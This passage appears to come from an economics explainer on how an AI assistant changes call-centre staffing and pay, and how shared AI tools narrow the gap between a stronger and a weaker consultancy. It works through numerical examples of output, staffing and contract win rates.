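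Pay by output protects the agents only while there is enough work. With 100 experienced agents and 150 novices, the centre could resolve 600 issues an hour without the assistant and can resolve 702 with it. If customers still bring only 600, the centre needs about 38 fewer novices. A bonus for the fastest tenth of agents would also turn part of the job into a contest, which would give the experienced agents reason to worry about the assistant.

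The second question in the table matters most for the centre. If AI can settle routine issues without an agent, the centre will need far fewer people. Those who remain would handle the unusual cases, where experience may matter more than it does now, so experts might keep their advantage in a much smaller profession.

Suppose that two consultancies bid for the same contracts, and clients score their proposals out of ten. The stronger firm's proposals deserve an average of 6.0 and the weaker firm's 4.5. Clients misjudge each proposal by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, so the stronger firm wins 86 per cent of the contracts. Both firms then adopt the same AI, and their proposals improve by the percentages that Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported for stronger and weaker consultants. The averages rise to 7.0 and 6.4, and the stronger firm's share of the contracts falls to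 66 per cent even though its proposals are 17 per cent better. If the weaker firm also learns to use the AI well enough to raise its average to 7.2, the stronger firm wins only 45 per cent.

The client benefits in each case and may also pay less, because two firms with equally good proposals may have to undercut each other until neither makes much profit.

The stronger firm can still compete on advantages that the AI has not evened out, such as data from earlier projects or a senior partner whom the client trusts to take responsibility. These would help it against the other consultancy, but would help less if the client could get equally good advice by running the same AI itself and hire neither firm.
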